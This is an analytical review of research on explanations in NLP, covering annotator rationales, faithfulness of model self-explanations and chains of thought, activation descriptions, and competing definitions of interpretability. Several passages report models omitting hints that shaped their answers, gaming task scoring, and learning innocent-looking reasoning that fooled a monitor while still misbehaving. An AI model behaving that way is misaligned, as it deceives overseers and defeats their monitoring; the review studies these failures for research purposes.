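The first premise is reasonable for answer keys but too strict for training data, because even CoS-E's poor explanations helped a model slightly. The conclusion is modest, since it would hold even if most explanations were valid.

Tan relies on Wilson and Keil's *The Shadows and Shallows of Explanation* (1998) to describe the gap between labelling and explaining. Their main example is a driver who knows that turning the key will start the car but cannot say in any detail why. People can therefore predict without being able to explain, but being able to explain also lets them make predictions, such as what will happen if part of the engine is missing. Wilson and Keil place understanding between prediction and explanation, and think it often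 remains unspoken. For example, a great athlete may understand a difficult move perfectly and still be unable to teach it to beginners.

Annotators understand the language they are reading, but may struggle to say, for example, how they recognised a remark as sarcastic. Tan's example is that people know they should not slap a stranger, but may be unable to justify this with a theory of morality.

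But few datasets need a theory of morality. Wilson and Keil accept that shallow explanations can be informative. A new driver benefits from hearing that the key sends power from the battery to a motor that turns the engine. Similarly, "it would hurt and frighten them" is a good enough reason not to slap strangers. The gap between predicting and explaining matters most when researchers want more detail than annotators can give.

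FEVER offers more direct evidence that labelling is easier than justifying. When Thorne and colleagues checked 227 examples themselves, they found only four with the wrong label. Most of the faulty examples had the right label but insufficient evidence. However, an annotator who rejected "Shakira is Canadian" because she is Colombian could have explained that decision. The evidence was insufficient only because the guidelines did not allow annotators to assume that a Colombian is not also Canadian.

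### Reports about one's own mind

Tan's main source on mistaken self-reports is a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (not the Wilson who wrote with Keil). In one of their experiments, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

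Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, they suggest something that would plausibly lead anyone to that choice, such as the quality of the knitting, and an outsider could make the same guess.

Critics have narrowed this conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that researchers should ask when people can report their mental processes accurately, not whether they can. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people are fairly reliable when they say aloud what they are thinking during a task, and less so when asked later why they did something. In a 2014 review, Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stocking experiment, suggesting that shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. Position would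 then have mattered only because it determined the order, and the shoppers could truthfully deny that they had chosen a pair for being on the right.

Most annotators write their explanations after they have chosen or received a label, which makes their accounts of their own thinking less reliable. Upol Ehsan and colleagues came closer to what Ericsson and Simon recommend by pausing a video game and having players explain their latest action aloud.

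How much it matters that annotators may not give their real reasons depends on the task. Anyone can check whether "a violin is an instrument" supports a label, however the annotator chose that label. Explanations for offensiveness ratings are harder to check, because a respectable reason can hide a prejudice. Tan cites research on admissions decisions in which people used legitimate information about candidates to justify preferences based on race.

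### Labels that come from events

In what Tan calls emulation tasks, models learn to imitate human judgements, so people supply the labels. In discovery tasks, the labels come from events in the world, such as whether a treatment worked or how widely a message spread. Models may find patterns in these events that people have missed. Most explanation datasets are for emulation tasks.

Film reviews fall between the two. Zaidan and colleagues took their labels from the reviewers' own numerical ratings, so annotators had to infer a fact about the reviewer. Their accuracies were between 92% and 97%. Annotators may be unable to infer how popular a message was, and their explanations could be guesses about a process that nobody understands.

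Telling annotators the outcome first might help, but an annotator who learns only that a message was popular has no new information about why. If the label were reversed, the same annotator could probably explain why the message had failed. Wilson and Keil point out that people can often explain events they could not have predicted. A fishing crew may not foresee a drop in the price of swordfish, but can easily explain it after learning that another boat has just landed a huge catch, because the catch is new information about the cause.

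### Explaining someone else's label

Annotators often have to explain a label that they did not choose. Workers for e-SNLI and CoS-E saw the correct label first. In the Zaidan study, one author marked passages in 1,800 film reviews to support labels that had already been assigned. If this annotator disagreed with the labels as often as the other annotators did, he or she would have rejected between 54 and 144 of them.

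People can find support even for a wrong label. In one part of the study, two annotators chose each review's label and the passages that supported it. In four passages that one annotator marked as reasons for a positive label, the other marked parts as reasons for a negative label, which was incorrect. One passage began, "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together", and readers could take either half as the important part.

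Explaining another person's action is harder still. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues showed annotators videos of someone driving and asked them to describe, as a driving instructor would, what the driver was doing and why. If the driver braked for something the video didn't show, the annotators could only guess why.

Dataset builders can have other people check the explanations as a precaution. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,365 reasons for given answers to questions about pronouns, and kept the 992 (about 73%) that at least four out of five further annotators found reasonable. But when a label is wrong, reviewers who see the same label may still accept a plausible explanation for it.

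Researchers can also let annotators object. Eric Lehman and colleagues allowed people to mark a question about a clinical trial as invalid, and Mucahid Kutlu and colleagues let them answer that the text had not helped them decide. Chiang and Lee gave their workers no such option and required them to mark at least one word, so anyone who disagreed with the label still had to support it.

Researchers would learn more if they asked annotators for their own label before asking them to explain anything. They would see which annotators disagreed with the dataset's label, and could avoid asking them to defend it. This need not take much longer. The two students in the Zaidan study needed 0.40 and 0.51 minutes per kilobyte of text to choose a label and mark passages, compared with 0.40 and 0.54 minutes to mark passages for a given label. But two of the paper's authors also tried both tasks, and choosing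 the label added 19% and 61% to their times.

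## Explaining the label, the person's judgement or the model's output

An annotator who defends someone else's label can explain why the label is correct but may not know why the other person chose it. Why a model predicts the same label is a third question, and a correct answer to one of these questions can be wrong for another.

Take an invented film review, "The plot makes no sense, but I laughed from start to finish", with the label "positive".

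| Explanandum | An explanation that could be true | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Why the label is correct | The reviewer's enjoyment outweighs the complaint about the plot. | Read the review and the definition of "positive". |
| Why an annotator chose it | The annotator had just read five harsh reviews, and this one seemed friendly by comparison. | Show the review to similar annotators after five kind ones. |
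| Why a classifier produced it | The word "laughed" raised the score for "positive", and the other words had little effect. | Replace "laughed" and see whether the output changes. |

These could all be true, but they support different predictions. If the classifier relies on "laughed", it will probably call "I laughed at how bad it was" positive too. That prediction doesn't follow from the reason the first label was correct.

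Researchers now use language models to explain people's decisions, which makes it easy to confuse the model's reasoning with the person's. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting what someone will choose, writing a plausible reason for the choice, and identifying what shaped it. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a woman will refuse a gamble, and generates the explanation that she dislikes losses. She may have refused because she overlooked the larger prize. A system that predicted her choice from other people's behaviour and took a reason from a psychology textbook would do as well on tests of prediction and plausibility as one that identified her actual reason.

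Wang points out that the model's reasoning text may misdescribe the person's computation even if it accurately reflects the model's own. A study that claims to explain decisions should therefore specify what it is explaining, such as sensitivity to losses, and look for evidence that a plausible story alone could not provide. To test for sensitivity to losses, researchers could present the same outcomes first as gains and then as losses, and see whether people's choices change as the explanation implies. Similarly, a model that writes explanations on an annotator's behalf can predict the annotator's label and give a good reason for it without capturing why the annotator chose it.

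### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents how the model produced its output. Researchers often measure plausibility by comparing an explanation with a human one, but this measure is rough because an explanation can convince readers without resembling anything an annotator wrote.

One of the two properties can be present without the other, as a simple sum shows. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added it to the 3 and the 5.

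The researchers also traced the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. They found two parallel paths. One roughly estimated the sum as near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using something like a memorised table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

The model's reply gives sound instructions for adding and helps show why 95 is correct, but it is a false account of how the model added. A faithful reply would have been that the sum was about 92 and had to end in 5. Many readers would find this less convincing, since it sounds like a lucky guess and doesn't show where the estimate came from.

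Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises in training, because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written but has to learn to do sums "in its head" without any such guide. If so, the two skills may be largely unrelated.

An explanation can be both plausible and faithful. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64 as part of a problem, its written steps matched internal features for the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes described a calculation that the researchers found no sign of.

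Anthropic acknowledges that this kind of analysis captures only a fraction of the model's computation, that the tools may introduce artefacts, and that understanding even a short prompt takes hours. The researchers may therefore have missed the cosine calculation. The evidence about addition is stronger, because they found a different route and could interfere with it. In one test, the model was completing a citation and used the feature for 6 plus 9 to work out the year. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the year changed from 1995 to 1998.

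### Does agreement with people show a good explanation?

One argument for scoring models' explanations against human ones goes as follows:

1. People state the right reasons for a correct label.
2. An accurate model relies on those reasons.
3. The more a model's explanation agrees with a human one, therefore, the better it explains the model's output.

The first premise holds for many easy examples, but e-SNLI and CoS-E contain plenty of explanations that just repeat the text or are unrelated to it. Even a good explanation may be one of several. For example, someone could add 36 and 59 by carrying, or by adding 60 to 36 and subtracting 1. Both methods are sound, but an explanation that describes the second would score badly if the annotator's explanation describes carrying.

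The second premise is weaker, because accuracy doesn't show how a model gets its answers. One classifier, for example, told Christian texts from atheist ones by their message headers. Defenders could reasonably reply that such tricks fail on new kinds of text, so a model that stays accurate everywhere must be using something that bears on the label. Even so, the model may not use what people use. Combining an estimate with a last digit is a general way to add two numbers, but hardly anyone would say they add that way.

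The conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. A language model that has learned from human explanations can reproduce one regardless of how it reached its answer. When the model's answer is wrong, a faithful explanation of the error would get a low score, even though a developer trying to fix the model would need it.

Agreement with people can still be worth measuring. A pupil who asks how to add 36 and 59 is helped more by the familiar method than by an account of Claude's internals. Once researchers have shown by experiment that an explanation is faithful, they can also compare it with a human one to find out whether the model relies on the same evidence as people do. A low score would then count against the model rather than the explanation.

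### When the model writes its reasoning first

Claude described carrying only after it had answered, so the description cannot have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought, the text that a language model writes before its answer, is a better candidate for a faithful explanation. It can help produce the answer because the model processes the steps it has already written as it generates the next ones.

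Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that it is still insufficient without further tests. They define an explanation as an account of why and how a model produced an output, and set four criteria for a faithful one:

- Causal relevance: changing a step should make a difference to the conclusion.
- Causal dependence: the conclusion should result from the written reasoning and not from something else.
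- Completeness: the text should disclose every critical cause, though not every computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning should meet the appropriate standards, such as those of logic.

One of their examples uses a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 centimetres. A model finds that the third side is 13 and adds the sides to get a perimeter of 30. Now suppose the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model changes its last step and its answer to 32 without mentioning the hint. The text still presents 32 as the sum of the sides, but it came from the hint.

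Soundness does not belong among Barez and colleagues' four criteria for faithfulness, because it tests whether the text explains why the answer is correct. A model that reasons badly and writes down exactly how it did so has given a faithful report. Barez and colleagues concede for this reason that soundness is not strictly required, yet a few lines later they call the four criteria jointly necessary.

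They collect evidence of several kinds of failure. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues rearranged the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on one set of tasks. In other studies, models made a mistake in one step and then used the right value later without correcting the earlier text. For example, a model might give the third side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, in the next line.

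Yanda Chen and colleagues put a suggested answer in the prompt and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the suggestion's influence about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a study by James Chua and Owain Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned such hints 59% of the time. The difference between DeepSeek-R1's two figures suggests that these rates depend a good deal on the test.

Barez and colleagues also cite Claude's reply about 36 + 59, but this is weak evidence about chains of thought because Claude gave the reply after the answer. The square-root example is more relevant, and in that case the written steps matched what the researchers found inside the model.

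### How often researchers rely on it

To see how other researchers treat chains of thought, Barez and colleagues collected the 1,000 most recent papers of at least eight pages that mentioned the technique in their abstracts. They had GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, sort them into five levels.

| Level | Role of the interpretability claim | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | No claim | 631, together with L1 |
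| L1 | A passing mention, such as an adjective in the abstract | Counted with L0 |
| L2 | The paper presents the text to people as an explanation, but its main results do not depend on this | 152 |
| L3 | The method treats the text as an account of the model's internal computation, for example to diagnose errors | 186 |
| L4 | An argument about safety or deployment relies on the text | 31 |

The 217 papers in the top two levels based central claims on using chain of thought to interpret the model. The share of such papers was higher in medicine (14 of 35) and autonomous robots (14 of 37), but not noticeably higher in law and finance (3 of 13).

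These figures cover papers from April 2024 to June 2025. Barez and colleagues found no decline in such claims over that period, but Chen's study of hints, for example, appeared only in its last weeks, so few of the 1,000 papers could have taken it into account. GPT-4o judged short excerpts instead of whole papers, and many of the excerpts came from text around words such as "interpretability". A paper in the top two levels may still have correct results, since someone who looks for a model's errors by reading its chain of thought may well find real ones.

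### Correct answers with faulty steps

A program cannot easily check reasoning in ordinary language, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used artificial school mathematics problems for which the correct steps are known. They trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on valid solutions to problems of up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer problems. On the hardest ones, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid steps. More than half of these solutions used the wrong quantities but contained no mistakes in form or arithmetic.

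In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the intestine). To find the number of organs in a manatee, the model should add the glands to the ilea. If it adds the manatees to the ilea instead, it gets the same total because there are as many manatees in a marsh as glands in a manatee, but the step does not explain why the total is right.

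In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on solutions that belonged to different problems. It never wrote a valid solution, yet it answered about 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. Most of its correct answers were to short problems, which it could apparently solve without useful written steps. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy was about 20%, little better than the 15% from always answering zero. Lightly scrambling the training solutions barely reduced accuracy, even on the hardest problems, although the model then wrote no valid solutions.

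Puduppully and colleagues stress that they measured whether the steps justified the answer, not whether the steps recorded how the model reached it. A model that wrote down the wrong sum about manatees may have computed that sum. Its text would then explain the output faithfully but be a bad explanation of why the answer is correct. The models were also tiny by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about larger ones.

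### When a model settles on its answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, examined the internal states of nine open models as they worked through seven sets of problems. After each written step, they converted the model's internal state into probabilities for possible next words. They treated the answer as settled once the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and checked whether it had appeared in the text by then. The internal signal and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps on average. Agreement varied with the task, from 91.4% for one model on logic problems to 4.4% for another on planning problems.

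The most common mismatch, 58.0% of those detected, was a step the model wrote after the internal signal had stopped changing. Replacing the text of these steps hardly changed accuracy, so much of that text was unnecessary for the answer.

Li and colleagues call these steps "confabulated", but use the word only to describe their timing. A late step can be true. Someone who sees at once that 15% of 200 is 30 may still write out correct working for a colleague. The working would mislead only if the writer pretended not to know the answer yet. The measure is crude because it follows only the correct answer, so it cannot show when a model settled on a wrong one. It also counts an answer as unstated until the words appear, even if the previous line makes it obvious.

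Other reasoning text has a large effect on the answer. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each list had an expected item, here Albert Einstein, that the models normally included more than 99% of the time. The researchers then planted a sentence in the model's reasoning that gave a reason to leave the item out. Some reasons were extreme (hatred of humans) and others milder (pseudoscientists had misused Einstein's name). With the planted sentence, the models included that item in only 7% to 44% of lists.

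Next, the researchers asked each model why it had omitted the item. The models acknowledged the extreme reasons in 1.0% to 17.9% of their replies and the milder ones in 14.2% to 70.9%. Otherwise they mostly gave unrelated reasons, such as wanting scientists from a variety of fields. The rates may be higher for lists that did omit the item, because the totals imply that the researchers asked the question after every list. DeepSeek-R1, for example, kept the item in 43.6% of its lists despite the milder reasons, so it had no omission to explain in those cases.

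Text that a model writes before its answer can therefore help cause that answer, even if the explanation it gives afterwards is false. A study that finds one unfaithful has not shown that the other is too.

### Can reasoning text be useful without being complete?

Barez and colleagues mention Zaman and Srivastava's caution that tests with planted hints can overstate unfaithfulness. One reason to take this seriously is that a model can omit a cause without inventing one. It might work through a problem properly, arrive at the answer the hint suggested, and leave out the hint because it only confirmed the result. Its text would be incomplete, but the written steps could still have produced the answer. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is dangerous. That is true for someone who has to rule out hidden influences, but it doesn't show that the written steps played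 no part in producing the answer.

A model may also make the opposite mistake and write steps that have no effect on its answer, even if it mentions every hint. Researchers can test for this by deleting or rewording a step to see whether the answer changes. But the edited text may be unlike anything the model would write, and the answer could change for that reason alone.

A partial account is enough for some purposes, such as monitoring a model for cheating, where only part of the plan needs to appear in the text. On difficult tasks, the model may also need to write out intermediate steps, which makes them harder to hide. Bowen Baker and colleagues found that chains of thought revealed when models were gaming the scoring of their tasks. But when training rewarded models for text that looked innocent to a monitor, they learned to write such text and continued to misbehave.

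Even when a model needs to write something before its answer, the meaning of the words may not matter. In some experiments, models performed better when they first produced meaningless dots.

Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying from similar cases in its training data, but justifies it with textbook medicine. The justification explains why the diagnosis is correct, so a doctor can use it to check the diagnosis, but not to predict which patients the model will misdiagnose. That depends on how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that people continue to use chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but report tests of faithfulness whenever they present one as an explanation of the model.

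This kind of monitoring may be getting harder. Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that methods for inspecting a model's internal activity have become more urgent.

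### Descriptions of a model's internal activity

A language model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers, called an activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to turn these numbers into English. The method uses two copies of a model. One writes a short description of an activation, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Anthropic trains the two together and scores them on how close the recovered numbers are to the originals.

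Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the descriptions explanations, although they describe an intermediate state of the model rather than a label or an output. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that the scoring rewards descriptions for identifying an activation, not for being true of it. A library's shelf mark leads a reader to the right book, but it needn't contain anything true about the plot. Likewise, a description could let the second copy recover the numbers while being wrong about what they do in the model.

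Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train the model on summaries of ordinary text, then penalise it for departing from that style. This makes its descriptions readable, but not necessarily accurate. They acknowledge that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so they checked their main findings by other methods.

In one case, a model was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, and the description of its activation included a plan to end with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, recovered an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two activations to alter the model's internal state. The line then ended in "mouse" about half the time.

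Šekrst and Geld accept that such experiments show a causal connection between the state and the output, but doubt that the experiments confirm everything in the description. In tests before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, some descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested, although it had not written this. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, the signs of this belief changed as expected. But a state that registered only how artificial a prompt looked, without any belief about being tested, would have changed in the same way.

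A description can be useful without being a full explanation, though the objection is right about the training score. Descriptions of early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 suggested that the model was treating an English-speaking user as Russian, though nothing in the prompt implied this. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses. Much like a good highlight, the descriptions directed the researchers to something relevant and left them to work out how it produced the behaviour.

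According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic looks for general themes in the descriptions rather than trusting single claims, and accepts that mistakes about a model's internal reasoning are harder to catch than mistakes about the text the model was given. Even if the descriptions often led researchers to real problems, that would not settle whether they are faithful, because a description can lead to a real problem for the wrong reason.

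## Interpretation, interpretability and explainability

A faithful account of how a model reached its output may still not help someone who has to act on that output. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski therefore distinguishes explanation from interpretation. An explanation describes the process that generated an output, while an interpretation describes what the output means for people's purposes so that they can make a decision.

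Broniatowski's example is a car whose "check engine" light comes on. The explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel. The interpretation, for the driver, is that the car needs a mechanic. The driver can act on the interpretation without knowing about fuel flow, but the mechanic needs the explanation because the light can also come on when a sensor is faulty and the engine is fine.

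For the sentence about Ana Ruiz and her husband Tom Lee, the explanation is that the words "her husband" raised the classifier's score for "married". The bank's compliance officer can't do much with that score. The interpretation is that the officer should check whether the rules on family members apply to Lee, but this advice doesn't help a developer who is trying to fix the classifier.

Neither reply shows that the label is correct. If the classifier wrongly answered "married" for "Ana Ruiz and her husband met Tom Lee", the officer would start checking a man with no known family tie to Ruiz. A good interpretation therefore has to account for how often the system is wrong. If half of its "married" labels are mistaken, the label means that the officer should ask the client before recording Lee as her husband.

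### Gist and exact detail

Broniatowski bases the distinction on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological account in which people store the same information in several forms at once. A verbatim representation keeps the exact details, and a gist keeps the basic meaning. Someone who reads that there is a 6% chance of rain may remember the number and, separately, that the day will probably be dry.

The simplest gists distinguish "some" from "none", and slightly more precise ones distinguish "more" from "less". People prefer to decide using the least precise version that still separates their options. They form the gist in parallel with the details rather than deriving it from them, so Broniatowski does not expect a more detailed explanation to produce a better interpretation. In a supporting experiment cited in the report, a model with only a few features, which should have been easy to follow, did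 not improve people's predictions and may have made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

A gist can be simple and still require expertise. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a novice would rank a two-category classifier that is right 26.7% of the time below one that is right 52.4% of the time. An expert would see that reversing the first classifier's answers makes it 73.3% accurate, while the second is hardly better than a coin toss.

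A medical example shows how much an interpretation depends on values. A model estimates a 5–10% probability that a patient's throat infection is bacterial, and recommends against antibiotics. The explanation shows the patient's symptoms, the weight the model gives to each, and how they combine into that probability. The interpretation is that antibiotics have almost no chance of helping, could cause side effects, and could harm other people by promoting resistance. But Broniatowski accepts that an experienced doctor might prescribe them anyway, reasoning that it is better to be safe than sorry. To that doctor, 5–10% means "possible" rather than "virtually nil". A system that supplies the interpretation therefore builds in a judgment about how large a risk is worth worrying about.

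The distinction is less clear in Broniatowski's example of an algorithm that advises a landlord to reject an applicant. The explanation gives the model's coefficients and shows that the applicant's score falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant is a risk because they have no rental history, and that they should build one. Yet Broniatowski also imagines a person explaining the rejection by saying that the applicant has no rental history and that such tenants are riskier, which is nearly the same as the interpretation.

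The applicant also needs the interpretation to describe the algorithm accurately. If the model actually rejected the application because of a postcode, building a rental history would not help. Advice about how to change an outcome depends on a faithful explanation, even if the person advised never sees that explanation. The driver's case is easier because going to a mechanic is sensible whatever caused the light to come on.

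### A survey of 43 users

*The Role of Individual User Differences in Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning* (Gleaves, Schwartz and Broniatowski, 2020) reports a test of whether users experience interpretability and explainability separately. Four teams had built systems that automatically assembled machine-learning models from a user's data. The researchers recruited 86 people to try these systems, and 43 completed at least one test and the survey that followed. The survey asked how much they agreed with statements such as "The system's results make sense to me" and with their opposites. The researchers averaged the responses to each statement and its opposite to produce 39 composite items.

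The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of items whose answers tend to rise and fall together. It produced four groups, or factors, which together explained 60% of the variance in the answers.

| Factor | Share of variance | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 38% | "The system provided me with new insight" |
| Interpretability | 12% | "I can explain what the system's results mean" |
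| Explainability | 5% | "The system allowed me to see how it made predictions" |
| Visualization | 5% | "The system's visualizations helped me to understand the task at hand" |

The correlation between interpretability and explainability was 0.33, so the two factors shared only about a tenth of their variance. Interpretability correlated more strongly with discovery, at 0.52. Gleaves and colleagues concluded that making sense of an output and understanding how a system generated it are distinct parts of a user's experience.

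With 43 people and 39 items, another sample could easily produce different groups. The explainability factor is especially fragile because only four items had a loading above 0.4 on it. (A loading measures how strongly an item is associated with a factor.) The highest, at 0.54, was for "I can explain the reasoning behind the predictions the model made". That item is close to Broniatowski's definition of explanation, but it loaded even more strongly on interpretability, at 0.64. Another item, about whether the system indicated the important features, loaded equally on explainability and visualization, which left only two items that belonged to explainability alone.

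The wording of the items may also have helped create the two factors. The three other explainability items begin with "The system" and are about what it showed or explained. The main interpretability items are about what the user can explain or make sense of. The item about the model's reasoning is worded like the interpretability items but its content is closer to the explainability items, which could be why it loaded on both factors. The two factors may therefore partly reflect the difference between people's opinions of the software and their opinions of themselves.

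The survey also measured perceived rather than actual understanding. Gleaves and colleagues call their evidence preliminary, and it is consistent with Broniatowski's distinction but does little to establish it. A stronger test would ask users to predict the system's next output, which requires some knowledge of the process, and then to choose what to do about it. If some users did well only at predicting and others only at choosing, the two abilities would clearly be different.

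### Rudin's two kinds of model

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses similar words for a different contrast. An interpretable model has a restricted form that lets people follow it directly. An explanation, in the sense Rudin criticizes, is a second model that imitates a model too complicated or secret for people to inspect.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. A model with three if-then rules, based only on age and past crimes, is about as accurate, and a judge can read all of it.

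An imitation of a model can match its predictions while relying on different features. Suppose an opaque model uses age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an imitation could match most of the model's predictions with a rule about race. A defendant given that rule as an explanation would be wrongly told that the model had relied on race. Rudin proposes calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

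Rudin also argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because a perfectly faithful one would be identical to the model and could replace it. This is true of explanations that imitate the whole model, but an explanation of a single output can be accurate without reproducing the rest of the model's behavior. Someone who removes "her husband" from a sentence and sees the label change learns that the label depended on those words, even if they know little else about the classifier.

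Rudin calls the three rules about age and past crimes interpretable because people can see how they produce an output. Broniatowski would call them explainable for the same reason. Broniatowski objects that simple models are easy to understand only for people with the right background, who may still be unsure what to do. In one study of pneumonia patients, a readable model associated asthma with a lower risk because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where the treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. A reader who saw this pattern in the model but didn't know about the intensive care might have concluded that patients with asthma needed less treatment.

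### Other definitions

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, call a system interpretable if it can explain things to people or present them "in understandable terms". This definition makes explaining one way of being interpretable, so it covers both the account of the classifier's score and the advice to the compliance officer. They add that a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive".

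Other authors define interpretability by what someone can understand about a decision. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) adopts Tim Miller's definition, the degree to which an observer can understand a decision's cause. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) follows Rudin and requires that a person be able to understand the decision process from the model alone. Both definitions concern what Broniatowski would call explanation.

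Calderon and Reichart (2024) write in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* that much of the NLP literature treats "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while many papers on explainable AI separate them. They use both terms for methods that extract insights about a system, and use "explanation" only when those insights are also communicated to the people who need them. For example, calculating how much each word contributed to a prediction would be an interpretability method, and presenting the scores with guidance on how to read them would be an explanation.

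*GFGE* also connects explanation with communication, but treats interpretation as something people do both before and after an explanation is given. An analyst interprets the evidence about a system and explains it to someone, who then interprets the explanation. On this account, the compliance officer has to interpret even a plain statement that "her husband" raised the score.

Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, discuss an earlier definition of an explanation as the features that contributed to a decision. They consider it too narrow because people often want to know how the system used those features. Their distinction between identifying features and describing how they are used closely resembles Tan's between evidence and proximal mechanisms, although Tan's concerns labels and theirs concerns AI systems.

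### What practitioners mean

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who worked on explainable NLP in companies or universities. Ten said explainability is about a model's output and decisions, "regardless of the model's inner workings and process", as one participant put it. Ten associated interpretability with understanding the model itself, including its internals.

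This is nearly the reverse of Broniatowski's usage, in which explanations describe the mechanism and interpretations concern the output. However, the participants connected explainability with *why* a model made a prediction, whereas Broniatowski's interpretation concerns what the prediction means for a decision. Under either usage, the advice to check the bank's rules would not explain why the classifier answered "married".

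Seven of the 15 also said that the two terms were interchangeable, so at least two people must have called them interchangeable while describing explainability as being about outputs. Dhaini and colleagues found that practitioners' terminology was more consistent than researchers'. The sample is too small to show how common each usage is, and only 15 of the 94 experts the team approached took part. But it does show that a developer and a client could agree on an "interpretable" system and expect different products.

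| Source | Interpretability or interpretation | Explainability or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Broniatowski | What an output means for a user's purpose | How a process generated the output |
| Rudin | A model that people can follow directly | A second model that imitates an opaque one |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | The ability to explain or present something understandably | One way of being interpretable |
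| Calderon and Reichart | Extracting insights about a system | "Explainability" means the same; an "explanation" also communicates the insights |
| *GFGE* | Deriving meaning from something | Constructing and communicating an account |
| Most participants in Dhaini and colleagues' interviews | Understanding a model's internals | Accounting for an output, regardless of internals |

### NIST's framework today

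NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines the terms as Broniatowski does. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns the meaning of its output in the context of the system's purpose. But the framework's chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists "explainable and interpretable" as a single characteristic, alongside others such as "safe" and "privacy-enhanced". A reader who saw only that list could easily take the words for synonyms.

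NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025, the White House instructed NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. That instruction doesn't affect the definitions of explainability and interpretability, but the revision could still change them.

### How many papers define their goal?

Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, that researchers have invented explanation methods faster than they have decided what the methods should achieve. To support this, they surveyed 617 papers from recent meetings of ICML and two other leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. They searched abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the corresponding nouns. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then selected the papers that claimed to be mainly about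 explainability and answered 20 yes-or-no questions about them.

In 77% of the papers, the main contribution was a new method. Only 11% contained a formal definition of explainability or interpretability, and 11% reported a study with users. In a smaller check of papers from ACL 2025, an NLP conference, 3.6% contained a formal definition.

The researchers checked Gemini's accuracy by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and agreed with it on 22 (88%). This small sample was spread over 20 different questions, so it is weak evidence of Gemini's accuracy on any one of them. If Gemini was wrong about definitions 12% of the time, it could have made as many errors as there were papers it marked as containing a definition. The 77% figure for new methods is more reliable, because they would still be in the majority at that error rate.

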